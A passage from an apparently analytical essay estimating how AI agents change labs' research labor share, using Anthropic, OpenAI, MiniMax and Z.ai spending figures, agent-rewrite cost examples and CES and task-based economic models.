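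The fall in compute's share of spending counts against neither. Compute spending nearly quadrupled between the two half-years, but all other spending grew faster, from about $0.9 billion to $8.0 billion.

Stock awards are an obvious possible explanation, since they become more expensive when a company's valuation rises sharply. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating result, which Sacra says excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Tully gives an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, against the reported loss of $693 million, so the excluded items came to $2.3 billion. Parekh gives an adjusted margin of minus 159 percent for the first half of 2025, which is a loss of $1.85 billion and leaves only about $0.25 billion of excluded items. The table repeats the calculation without these costs and adds the third quarter.

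| Period | Compute as a share of operating expenses | Without stock pay and non-cash donations |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 72% | 77% |
| First half of 2026 | 53% | 61% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 56% | 68% |

Excluding stock pay and donations hardly changes the fall between the two half-years, which is still about 16 points. These items account for about $2.1 billion of the $7.1 billion increase in costs other than compute. The other $5 billion came from cash pay and purchases that were neither pay nor computing.

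In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's expenses other than compute were about $5 billion, of which $1.86 billion went to personnel, including stock awards. Selling costs probably account for a good part of the remaining $3.2 billion. Sacra describes a large sales operation that works through cloud platforms, software companies and consulting firms, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times that of a year earlier.

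Donation matching had a large effect later, in the third quarter. Anthropic matches its employees' charitable donations, and Rijo reports $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for the program that quarter. These charges increased total expenses, so compute's share rose to 56 percent rather than 64 percent.

Compute's share of total expenses did fall from 72 to 53 percent, but the fall has little to do with how Anthropic does research. The compute line includes the cost of serving customers, and total expenses include the cost of finding them. Either could have changed the ratio even if the research organization stayed the same. Chan and colleagues' prediction concerns only research spending, which these figures don't show separately.

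### Pay against compute

Comparing pay with compute leaves out selling costs and charity. The result is still not the staff share, because it covers pay for all employees and computing for all purposes, but it is available for three companies on roughly the same basis. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the compute column is R&D compute plus customer inference. For Anthropic's third quarter of 2025, it is Sacra's nine-month figure minus the first-half figure. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

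| Company and period | All pay | All compute | Pay as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 48 | 180 | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 72 | 192 | 27% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | 489 | 2,047 | 19% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 1,857 | about 5,560 | 25% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 1,711 | 9,863 | 15% |

Anthropic's ratio rose by 6 points in nine months and then fell by 10 points in three. The filing gives reasons for the drop other than automation, though agents may well have done more work over the summer. The last two rows alone are therefore weak evidence that the company automated a great deal of work in that period.

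Nearly all of the fall in the ratio came from higher compute spending. If pay had stayed at its second-quarter level, the ratio would still have fallen to 16 percent. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the third quarter's computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. The filing doesn't give a percentage for the difference. If the premium was 50 percent, the same computing would have cost about $3.3 billion at multi-year prices, and the ratio would have been 17 percent. Anthropic expects to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term supply, which should raise the ratio a little.

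The remaining point came from pay, which fell by $146 million. Dina reports that the filing attributes the fall to some option awards having fully vested. A company spreads the cost of an award over the period in which the employee earns it, so the expense stops when that period ends. The employee may keep doing the same job, so lower personnel costs don't necessarily mean less human work.

Anthropic's ratio for the third quarter is 15 percent, but it would be 6 percent without the $1.1 billion of stock-based pay. Donation matching is arguably an employee benefit that belongs with pay, and including it would raise the ratio to 27 percent. Anthropic evidently doesn't count it there, since the $2.0 billion charge for matching is larger than the whole personnel line. For most purposes the reported 15 percent seems the most sensible figure, because employees accept stock in place of salary, while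 matched donations go to charities. A comparison between two labs requires figures that treat stock the same way.

Calculating Anthropic's staff share from this ratio also requires the fraction of pay that went to research staff and the fraction of compute that went to research. The accounts contain neither, so the next table shows the staff share under some plausible values.

| Research part of pay | Research part of compute | Staff share, second quarter of 2026 | Staff share, third quarter of 2026 |
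|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 29% | 18% |
| 50% | 60% | 22% | 13% |
| 75% | 40% | 39% | 25% |
| 75% | 60% | 29% | 18% |

Estimates of the staff share for the third quarter run from 13 to 25 percent, so its level remains quite uncertain, but the direction of change is clearer. If the research parts of pay and compute both stayed the same from one quarter to the next, the staff share fell by 9 to 14 points. With the research part of pay unchanged, the research part of compute would have had to drop by almost half, for example from 60 to 31 percent, to keep the staff share from falling. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the quarter, so customers probably took much of the new capacity, but a drop that large in three months seems unlikely.

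Labor's share for 2025 can be estimated more directly, though more roughly, by using Epoch AI's estimate of $4.1 billion for training as a stand-in for research compute. Four times third-quarter pay is about $2.0 billion, which makes labor's share 32 percent with all employees included. The training figure comes from *The Information*, a news outlet, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". The quarter's pay may also be a poor guide to the whole year, because Anthropic was growing so quickly. The 32 percent is well above the 19 percent in the earlier table, mainly because it excludes the computing that served customers.

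Anthropic's contracts suggest that pay will keep shrinking relative to compute. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Most of this sum is due in later years and shouldn't be added to current spending. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. If that approximates the year's compute expense and pay stays at its current rate of about $6.8 billion a year, the company-wide ratio will fall to 9 percent. Pay will probably grow, so the actual fall may be smaller. But existing contracts already determine a large part of next year's decline, regardless of how agents use the machines.

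### OpenAI

Outsiders have an estimate of OpenAI's research compute spending but no matching figure for pay. Denain and Wu put its R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024. Roughly $500 million of that went to final training runs, and spending on any agents that OpenAI's researchers used that year would be part of the other $4.5 billion. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, compared with fourfold at Anthropic (You), and agents have become far more capable since 2024.

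In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. These figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, as summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

The total of some $17 billion that went to Microsoft doesn't show what the machines were used for. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which means much of that money clearly paid for serving customers. Working out what the rest paid for would require OpenAI's internal records.

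Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, set out a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to publish a little more under ASU 2024-03, starting with its annual report for 2027, though it could still leave out agent inference.

The table lists what each company's published accounts report separately. A blank means that the company has published no such figure in its accounts.

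| Company and period | Pay | Research compute | Agent inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $48 million, all staff | $142 million | |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $72 million, all staff | $183 million, outside providers only | |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.711 billion, all staff | | |
| OpenAI, 2025 | | | |

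## How much agents change the staff share

No lab publishes what it spends on agents, so outsiders can only estimate the effect on the staff share by working through examples. The share can fall, rise or stay the same, depending on how a lab responds to its agents. Changes in spending on pay and experiments usually affect the share more than the agents' own cost, which can be very small for the amount of work they do.

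### When the staff share falls

With *W* for research pay, *A* for agent inference and *E* for experiment compute, dividing the top and bottom of the staff share by *W* gives

staff share = *W* / (*W* + *A* + *E*) = 1 / (1 + (*A* + *E*) / *W*).

The share therefore depends only on the ratio of research compute (*A* + *E*) to pay. It falls if and only if pay grows by a smaller percentage than research compute. A lab can double its spending on agents and still report a higher staff share, as long as pay grows faster than research compute as a whole.

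The example lab spends $300 million on pay and $700 million on experiments, and has no agents yet. To keep its staff share at 30 percent, it would have to add about 43 cents in pay (300/700 of a dollar) for each extra dollar of research compute. If it buys $100 million of agent inference, the share falls unless pay rises by at least $43 million.

For small changes there is a convenient approximation, in which *s* is the staff share:

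change in staff share ≈ *s* × (1 − *s*) × (growth of *W* − growth of (*A* + *E*)).

When the staff share *s* is 30 percent, *s* × (1 − *s*) is 0.21, so if research compute grows by 10 percent and pay doesn't grow, the share falls by about 2 percentage points. When *s* is 10 percent, the same growth lowers it by less than 1 point. Two labs that add agents at the same pace can therefore report quite different falls in the share.

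While agents are a small part of research compute, rapid growth in their use has little effect on the staff share. If $14 million of the lab's $700 million of research compute goes to agents, doubling their use raises compute spending by only 2 percent. A 2 percent increase in staff pay is enough to cancel the effect on the staff share.

The agent-inclusive labor share, (*W* + *A*) / (*W* + *A* + *E*), falls if *W* + *A* grows by a smaller percentage than *E*. If spending on experiments stays the same, the share rises or falls with the lab's combined spending on people and agents.

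### Three ways a lab might respond to agents

The table compares the example lab before it had agents with three versions of the same lab afterwards. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What the lab does | Pay | Agents | Experiments | Staff share | Agent-inclusive labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no agents | 300 | 0 | 700 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Adds agents to the same staff | 300 | 100 | 700 | 27.3% | 36.4% |
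| Replaces some staff with agents | 200 | 10 | 700 | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Adds agents and pays staff more | 400 | 100 | 700 | 33.3% | 41.7% |

If the lab keeps the same staff and adds agents, the staff share falls from 30 to 27.3 percent, while the combined share for staff and agents rises to 36.4 percent.

This assumes that the lab increases its budget to $1.1 billion. If it has a fixed number of chips, it might have to run the agents on machines that its researchers were using for experiments. Experiment compute would drop to $600 million, but research compute would stay at $700 million and the staff share at 30 percent. The agent-inclusive share would rise to 40 percent. A lab could hand much of its engineering to agents this way without changing its staff share.

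Replacing staff has a much larger effect. If agents that cost $10 million replace staff who were paid $100 million, the staff share falls to 22 percent. Nearly all of the fall comes from the smaller payroll, because the share would be 22.2 percent if the lab had cut the same jobs and bought no agents. A reader who saw only the share couldn't tell whether a lab had automated a third of its staff's work or had run short of money and given up on that work.

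Counting the agents as labor recovers only about one of the eight percentage points lost, because the work now costs a tenth as much. The lab really does spend a smaller share of its budget on research labor, though it gets the same amount of work done. If it spends the remaining $90 million on experiments, the staff share falls further, to 20 percent, and the agent-inclusive share falls to 21 percent.

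Agents can also make researchers more valuable. A researcher who can hand off her coding may test more ideas in a week, which gives the lab a reason to hire more people like her or to pay more to keep her. If pay rises to $400 million while the lab buys $100 million of agents, pay grows 33 percent and research compute only 14 percent. The staff share rises to 33.3 percent, but that isn't evidence that the lab makes little use of agents.

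The agent-inclusive share of 41.7 percent also needs careful interpretation. If the extra $100 million of pay went to new researchers, the lab gets more human work. If it all went to raises for existing staff, the lab may get no more human work than before, and part of the increase in the ratio reflects only higher pay.

Agents may also reduce the cost of experiments. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude spent just under four weeks optimizing more than 30 models that biologists use to study and design molecules. The models now run about four times as fast on average. If the example lab spent $10 million on agents that sped up a quarter of its experiments by the same factor, those experiments would cost $44 million instead of $175 million. The staff share would rise to 34 percent if the lab didn't use the freed chips for new experiments.

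Agents automatically lower the staff share only when pay and experiments stay fixed. Otherwise, the share depends on the lab's decisions about hiring, salaries and chips, which it may make for reasons unrelated to agents.

### Three prices for the same work

In the replacement example, the agents cost the lab $10 million. Customers would probably pay more than that for the same inference, and people used to earn $100 million for the same work. A reader who counts agents as labor still has to choose which of these three amounts to use.

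The table shows the agent-inclusive share for the lab that replaced some of its staff, recalculated on the assumption that customers would pay three times the lab's cost.

| Price of the agents' work | Value of the work | Agent-inclusive labor share |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own cost | $10 million | 23.1% |
| The public token price | $30 million | 24.7% |
| The pay of the people replaced | $100 million | 30.0% |

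The lab's own cost is the right price for finding out how a lab divides its spending, since it is the only one of the three that adds up to what the lab spent. But it is a poor measure of how much work agents do. If better chips halve the cost of inference, the lab's spending on agents also halves, even though the agents do just as much. The figure also depends on who pays for idle chips. When chips are scarce, it leaves out the income the lab gives up by not selling chip time to customers.

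Outsiders have little information about what agent inference costs Anthropic. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. That expense includes more than serving customers, so customers paid on average at least 1.72 times the cost of the computing they used. Anthropic's own cost for a given amount of agent inference is therefore probably less than 60 percent of what it charges, and could be much less.

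The public token price shows what an outside company would pay for the same inference. It also approximates the revenue a lab loses when its agents use chips that customers wanted. Anyone can look it up and use it to compare labs that calculate their costs differently. But it includes the seller's profit, and the seller can change it at any time. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. After such cuts, a lab that valued its agents at list prices would report lower agent spending for the same work. List prices also don't exist for the unreleased models that labs use internally.

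Pricing the agents' work at the wages of the people they replaced is the best way to judge whether the amount of research labor has changed. In the replacement example it hasn't, and the corrected share returns to (200 + 100) / (200 + 100 + 700), or 30 percent. However, this is no longer a share of spending, because the $1 billion total includes $90 million that the lab never spent.

Valuing agents' work at an engineer's wage also assumes that the lab would otherwise have paid people to do it. That is reasonable for jobs that people used to do, but researchers also give agents jobs they would never have given a colleague, such as drawing the same chart in twelve ways. Valuing all of the work at that wage would greatly exaggerate the growth in research labor.

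### What agents' work costs at list prices

AI companies charge for inference by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. They charge more for output tokens, which the model generates, than for input tokens, which it receives. An agent sends much of the same text to the model repeatedly as it works. The company can store the results of processing that text, and it charges much less for these cached tokens.

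*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most coding, costs half as much for input and output and the same for cached tokens.

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is a large job with a detailed bill. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate its 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. Some copies wrote code and others checked it for mistakes, while Sumner watched the output and adjusted their instructions.

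Sumner puts the bill at around $165,000 at the prices of the time. In *Two Meters*, paddo (2026) notes that Anthropic cut the price of cached tokens from $1.00 to $0.25 per million in September without changing the model's other two rates. In November, Anthropic cut all three rates by a fifth. The table shows the cost of the tokens from the Bun rewrite at the old and new rates.

| Kind of token | Number | Cost at Fable 5 rates | Cost at Fable 5.2 rates |
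|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 5.9 billion | $59,000 | $47,200 |
| Output | 690 million | $34,500 | $27,600 |
| Cached input | 72 billion | $72,000 | $14,400 |
| Total | 78.6 billion | $165,500 | $89,200 |

The same tokens cost 46 percent less in November than in July. If the lab that added $100 million of agents had used this mix of tokens and valued them at list prices, its agent spending would have dropped to $54 million. With the same staff and agents doing the research, its staff share would have risen from 27.3 to 28.5 percent, and its agent-inclusive share would have fallen from 36.4 to 33.6 percent.

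Token count is also a poor measure of work. More than 90 percent of the tokens in the Bun rewrite were cached input, which is mostly text the agents had already processed. A lab that reported only its total token use could double the figure by having agents reread longer files.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the rewrite by hand. If each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $1.5 million, about nine times the list price in July and 17 times the price in November. The 10-to-1 ratio in the replacement example is therefore realistic for at least some engineering work. The list price leaves out Sumner's own time and all the work done after he merged the new code, including 11 rounds of security review and fixing 19 known faults that the rewrite had introduced.

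But Anthropic didn't save $1.5 million. Sumner writes that the team would never have spent a year on a rewrite, and that "the realistic alternative was to do nothing", so Anthropic would otherwise have paid people close to nothing for this work. The $1.5 million is what people would have charged for it. That figure is the better measure of how much engineering the agents did, but it doesn't measure work taken away from employees.

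A similar project at GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, cost even less relative to its size. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how agents rewrote the software that runs Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The lead engineer, Stephen Toub, said the work took around $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of his time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

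Staff time adds to the $120,000. Jovanović (2026) says in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use it. At $500,000 a year, Toub's three weeks would add about $29,000. A team of five at the same pay would have cost $2.5 million for one year or $5 million for two, so the agents probably still did the work for a small fraction of what people would have cost. As with Bun, the cost of a human team is hypothetical, since Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

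A bill of $120,000 would lower the example lab's staff share from 30 percent to 29.996 percent. A hundred such projects would cost $12 million and lower the share to 29.6 percent. People would have charged $2.5 million per project for the same work, or $250 million in total, which is five sixths of the lab's payroll. The agent-inclusive share would be 30.8 percent if the agents' work were valued at the token price and 44 percent at the human price.

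Rewrites are unusually easy to automate, though. As Engineer's Codex explains, the existing program serves as a specification for the new one, while a new product often has no clear standard of success. Willison (2026) considers Bun's test suite crucial, because the agents could use it to check whether the new code behaved like the old. Much of AI research has no such test. To find out whether a new mixture of training data is better, researchers have to train a model on it. The savings on rewrites are therefore more relevant to a lab's engineering than to its choice of experiments.

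Even for coding, the price per token doesn't reliably predict the price of a finished task. Franzen gives costs for FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its High effort setting. Opus 5.5 has lower token prices but cost $12.82 at its Max setting for a nearly identical score. At Max, Fable's average cost rose to $44.70, and it scored lower than at the cheaper Xhigh setting. So a lab could increase *A* considerably by changing a setting and get no more usable work.

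Fable scored 49.1 percent at Xhigh. At that rate, about half of the attempts fail, so each usable change costs about twice as much as each attempt. Someone also has to check which attempts failed, and if an employee does this, the cost is part of *W*.

### Agents compared with experiments

Agents can also do research cheaply. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a biology project in which agents searched DNA data with only high-level direction from scientists and found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. According to Sacra, about 950 agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours.

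The total doesn't separate input tokens from output tokens, so the list price can only be given as a range. At Fable 5.2 rates, the tokens would cost $1,680 if they were all uncached input and $8,400 if they were all output. At Opus 5.5 rates, they would cost half as much. If the total includes cached tokens in the same proportion as the Bun rewrite, the Fable price drops to about $240. An outside customer who ran the agents on Anthropic's hosted service would also pay $0.08 per agent for each active hour, adding at most $1,600. The maximum for the whole run is therefore $10,000, about one week's pay for an employee who earns $500,000 a year.

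The number of agents makes the project sound much larger. If all 950 had worked for the full 21 hours, they would have put in nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. But each agent would have used only about three tokens a second, including everything it read. Models can process tokens much faster than that, so probably either the agents spent most of the time waiting for other programs or many of them ran only briefly. Neither the number of agents nor their running time is a reliable guide to their cost.

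The computing that an agent orders can cost more than the agent itself. In another biology project, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on rented chips for each protein it was trying to target, enough for about 2,500 hours on an Nvidia H100. That budget for a single protein was larger than the highest estimate of the token cost for all 950 agents. In AI research, the corresponding expense is experiment compute.

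How large that expense will be relative to agents is uncertain. One participant in an online forum expected that, by the time agents greatly speed up AI research, labs would spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference. The ratio could be much larger if agents don't need to do a great deal of reasoning for each task. To illustrate the cost of experiments, the same participant imagined giving each researcher 2,000 chips at $2 an hour. Over a year that comes to

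2,000 × $2 × 24 × 365 ≈ $35 million.

A researcher who used $7,000 of inference a day, as the 90th-percentile researcher at OpenAI did in August 2026, would use $1.75 million over 250 working days, a twentieth of the cost of the chips. The figure of 2,000 chips per researcher is an assumption. If a lab gave each researcher only 200, the chips would cost twice as much as the inference. The estimate is a forecast to be tested against real spending.

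Another participant gave a reason why labs would keep spending heavily on experiments even if coding became very cheap. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for training runs. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 0.05 + 0.5, or 55 percent, of the original time. Output rises by only about 80 percent, and researchers then spend most of their time waiting for chips to finish training runs.

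If experiments cost at least five times as much as agents, agents can have only a limited direct effect on the staff share. The example lab, which spends $700 million on experiments, would then spend at most $140 million on agents. If its payroll stayed the same, its staff share would be at least 26.3 percent and its agent-inclusive share at most 38.6 percent. A larger fall in the staff share would have to come from a smaller payroll or more spending on experiments.

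Measured at the lab's own cost, even the agent-inclusive labor share can fall as automation nears completion. With the same ratio, a lab with no human researchers would have a staff share of zero and an agent-inclusive share of at most *A* / (*A* + 5*A*), or about 17 percent, compared with 30 percent when people did all the work. The lab might be getting many times as much research labor as before while spending a smaller part of its budget on it.

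The limit may not hold for long. At OpenAI, coding agent use has recently been doubling about every month. If the example lab were spending on agents at an annual rate of $7 million, or 1 percent of its spending on experiments, monthly doubling would take that rate past $140 million within five months. The lab would soon run short of chips. Its staff share would stay the same if it took chips from experiments, but would fall if it rented more or took them from customers.

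## Why growth in experiments can produce the same share

Two hypothetical labs each spent $300 million on research staff and $700 million on experiments last year, for a staff share of 30 percent. This year each has doubled its budget to $2 billion and kept the same payroll. The first lab is training larger models and spends all the new money on experiments. The second uses agents to write code and monitor training runs, and splits the new money equally between experiments and agents.

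| | Staff | Experiments | Agents | Staff share | Agent-inclusive labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lab | 300 | 1,700 | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Second lab | 300 | 1,200 | 500 | 15% | 40% |

The staff share has halved at both labs. People still do all the research work at the first, while agents account for more than 60 percent of what the second spends on research labor.

Outsiders who lack the breakdown might try to infer it from economic theory. Economists face a similar problem with factories, where the wage share of costs can fall because machines have become cheaper or because they have taken over jobs. Economists often estimate how much price changes alone would have moved the share, then attribute the rest to changes in who does the work.

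### How cheaper compute affects the share

A production function is a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Let *H* be the hours that research staff work, *C* the chip-hours the lab uses, and *R* the resulting research effort. A standard choice is

*R* = [*a* × *H*^*p* + (1 − *a*) × *C*^*p*]^(1/*p*), where *p* = 1 − 1/σ.

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much the research depends on staff. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a lab replaces one input with the other when their relative price changes. Economists call the function CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, because σ is the same at every mix of inputs.

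Suppose a staff hour costs *w* and a chip-hour costs *r*. A lab that wants the most research for its money will adjust the mix until an extra dollar of staff time adds as much as an extra dollar of chip time. For the CES function, that condition is

*a* × *H*^(−1/σ) / *w* = (1 − *a*) × *C*^(−1/σ) / *r*.

Solving for the number of chip-hours per staff hour gives

*C* / *H* = [(1 − *a*) / *a*]^σ × (*w* / *r*)^σ.

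If σ is 0.5 and staff time becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to chip time, the lab uses about 5 percent more chip-hours for each staff hour. Total pay is *wH* and total compute spending is *rC*, so the ratio of pay to compute is

*wH* / *rC* = [*a* / (1 − *a*)]^σ × (*w* / *r*)^(1 − σ).

When compute gets cheaper, *w*/*r* rises. If σ is below 1, the exponent 1 − σ is positive, so total pay rises relative to compute spending and the staff share goes up. If σ is above 1, the exponent is negative and the share goes down. The table shows how the staff share changes in a lab that starts at 30 percent when the price of chip time halves and salaries stay the same.

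| Elasticity of substitution | Chip-hours per staff hour | New staff share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 37.7% |
| 1 | Twice as many | 30.0% |
| 2 | Four times as many | 17.6% |

With an elasticity of 2, the lab responds to the lower price by using so many more chips that its compute spending doubles relative to its payroll. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses more chips per researcher but spends less on them relative to payroll. Inputs are called complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

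### Tasks that move from people to machines

In this formula, cheaper compute changes how much of each input a lab buys but not what each input does. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that such a formula describes automation poorly. An industrial robot takes over a job that only a person could do before, such as welding, rather than making every machine in the factory more productive.

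They treat production as a list of tasks, each of which goes either to labor or to capital, meaning machines and software. Applied to a lab, and leaving out general improvements in the productivity of staff or chips, their equation for the labor share becomes

staff share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − *g*) / *g*) × (*r* / *w*)^(1 − σ)].

Here *g* is called the task content of labor, roughly the fraction of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. Automation lowers *g*, which lowers the share at any elasticity σ. A change in the price of compute affects the share only through the second term, so its effect depends on σ.

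If we choose the units of staff time and chip time so that *r*/*w* starts at 1, the staff share starts at *g*. If a lab with a staff share of 30 percent hands a sixth of its staff's task content to agents, the share falls to 25 percent, whatever the elasticity, as long as prices don't change. A historical example is American farming between about 1850 and 1870, when horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual work and labor's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent.

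New work for people raises *g* again. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced the demand for labor in the United States by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks increased it by 0.47 percent. The two effects nearly canceled out, so the labor share stayed steady despite a great deal of automation. The same could happen at a lab where agents write the code and researchers use the time saved to check it.

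Some new tasks suit machines instead. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention such tasks in a footnote, with automated detection as an example, and then set them aside. These tasks matter much more in AI research. If a lab starts running a new kind of very large experiment, compute does a bigger part of the research even though people haven't handed any of their tasks to machines. In the equation, *g* falls just as it does when agents take over coding.

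### The best case for using the share

If researchers and experiments are complements, cheaper compute alone should raise the staff share. If a lab's share falls while its compute gets cheaper, the lab must have changed how it does research, and the obvious change in 2026 is that agents have taken over some of the work. Even a small fall could be evidence of a lot of automation. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price of chip time should have raised the share from 30 to 37.7 percent, so a lab that reports 25 percent is nearly 13 points below the share expected from the price change alone.

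Oberfield and Raval (2012) applied this reasoning to American manufacturing. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 between capital and labor and concluded that price changes alone could not account for the fall in labor's share. Other estimates for whole economies or industries also tend to fall below 1. Stewart and Li (*Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*) cite a survey that favored 0.4 to 0.6, though some estimates exceed 1. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses capital's share of spending, traced through the supply chain, to look for industries coming close to running without human labor.

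AI research is plausibly similar. Ideas have to be tested, so more ideas are of little use to a lab with no spare chips. But Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, also give the opposing argument that researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones, or working out the details on small models first. If they can do this easily enough, labor and compute are substitutes, and cheaper compute lowers the staff share even without agents.

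*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used a middle value in its main growth model, setting the elasticity at exactly 1. Under that assumption, prices can't change the share, so any fall would have to come from a change in how research works. The paper also tested whether its results held if scientists were harder to replace with compute.

Even with complements, the best case also assumes that the lab can buy as much computing as it wants, can hire as quickly as it wants, and will need no more computing per experiment than before. None of these assumptions describes the AI industry well in 2026.

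### Rationed chips

The CES formula assumes that a lab chooses its mix of staff and chips at going prices. In October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that computing was in short supply and that projects were competing for it. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing in favor of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI.

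Suppose the example lab wants to spend $1 billion on experiments but can get only $700 million worth of chip time. When a new data center opens, it buys the rest. Its staff share drops from 30 to 23 percent, although prices and people's tasks haven't changed. The share was too high during the shortage because the lab couldn't buy all the computing it wanted.

Spending is a particularly poor guide to the value of chips when a lab is short of them, because an extra chip-hour is then worth much more to its research than the price it pays. As more chips arrive, each additional one is worth less. If staff and chips are complements, the total value of computing falls relative to that of staff time, even as the bill for computing rises. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an input's share of spending equals its contribution to research only if the lab minimizes its costs. Otherwise, they argue,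 the shares still reflect what the lab believes about the value of its inputs. That is reasonable if the lab misjudges its needs, but not if it knows it needs more chips and can't get them.

A shortage can also raise the price of chip time, which reverses the prediction. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 50 percent price increase lowers the staff share from 30 to 26 percent. The premium that Anthropic paid for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 would have had this effect. Anyone who reads a falling share as a sign of automation first needs to check that compute became cheaper for that lab in that period, because a long-run decline in chip prices doesn't establish this.

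The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes startups that may have committed to more servers than they can use. Until such a company rents out the spare servers, it pays for chips that run neither experiments nor agents. The earlier contract therefore keeps staff's share of its spending low.

### Hiring lags and rising pay

A lab can use a new cluster as soon as it is running, but recruiting a researcher takes months, and she then needs more time to learn the code. When a lab expands quickly, its compute spending can therefore grow faster than its payroll, even if it intends to restore the old balance later.

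Anthropic's growth gives a sense of how large this effect could be. According to You, its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that its headcount grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. If the example lab increased its compute spending fourfold and its staff two and a half times each year, and kept pay per person the same, its staff share would fall from 30 to 21 percent in the first year and to 14 percent in the second. To keep the share at 30 percent, the lab would have to raise pay per person by 60 percent every year.

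OpenAI's staff and compute spending grew at more similar rates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that its staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, while its compute spending tripled. At those rates, the example lab's share would fall to 25 percent after one year. These comparisons are rough because the staff figures include employees outside research, the compute figures include computing for customers, and the periods don't match exactly. But most of the headcount growth happened before agents could do much research, so a gap of this size can arise without automation.

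A hiring lag should eventually close. If the staff share recovers once recruits arrive, the earlier fall was probably temporary. If it doesn't, the lab may have found that it needs fewer people because agents do the work, or it may still be unable to find the people it wants. A reader would have to wait a year or two to see that the share had not recovered, and still couldn't be sure why.

Rising pay works in the other direction. Only the ratio *w*/*r* enters the formula, so doubling salaries has the same effect on labor's share as halving the price of chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, either change raises the share from 30 to 37.7 percent. A lab that automates much of its research but raises pay to compete for the remaining researchers could therefore report a steady share.

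Pay for a few people can also distort the staff share. If the example lab made a single payment of $2.7 billion, as Google did for Shazeer's return, and recorded all of it as pay, its staff share for that year would be 81 percent. Even ordinary salaries are hard to treat as a cause independent of automation. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation. If they are right, automation itself raises *w*, and subtracting the effect of higher pay from the change in the share also removes part of the effect of automation.

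### Experiments that grow with the models

The most serious difficulty for the best case is that a lab needs chip-hours to run experiments, and some of these experiments have to grow along with its best models because results from small models don't always carry over to larger ones.

Whitfill and Wu include this in a second version of their model. They replace research compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its frontier models:

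number of near-frontier experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute of frontier models.

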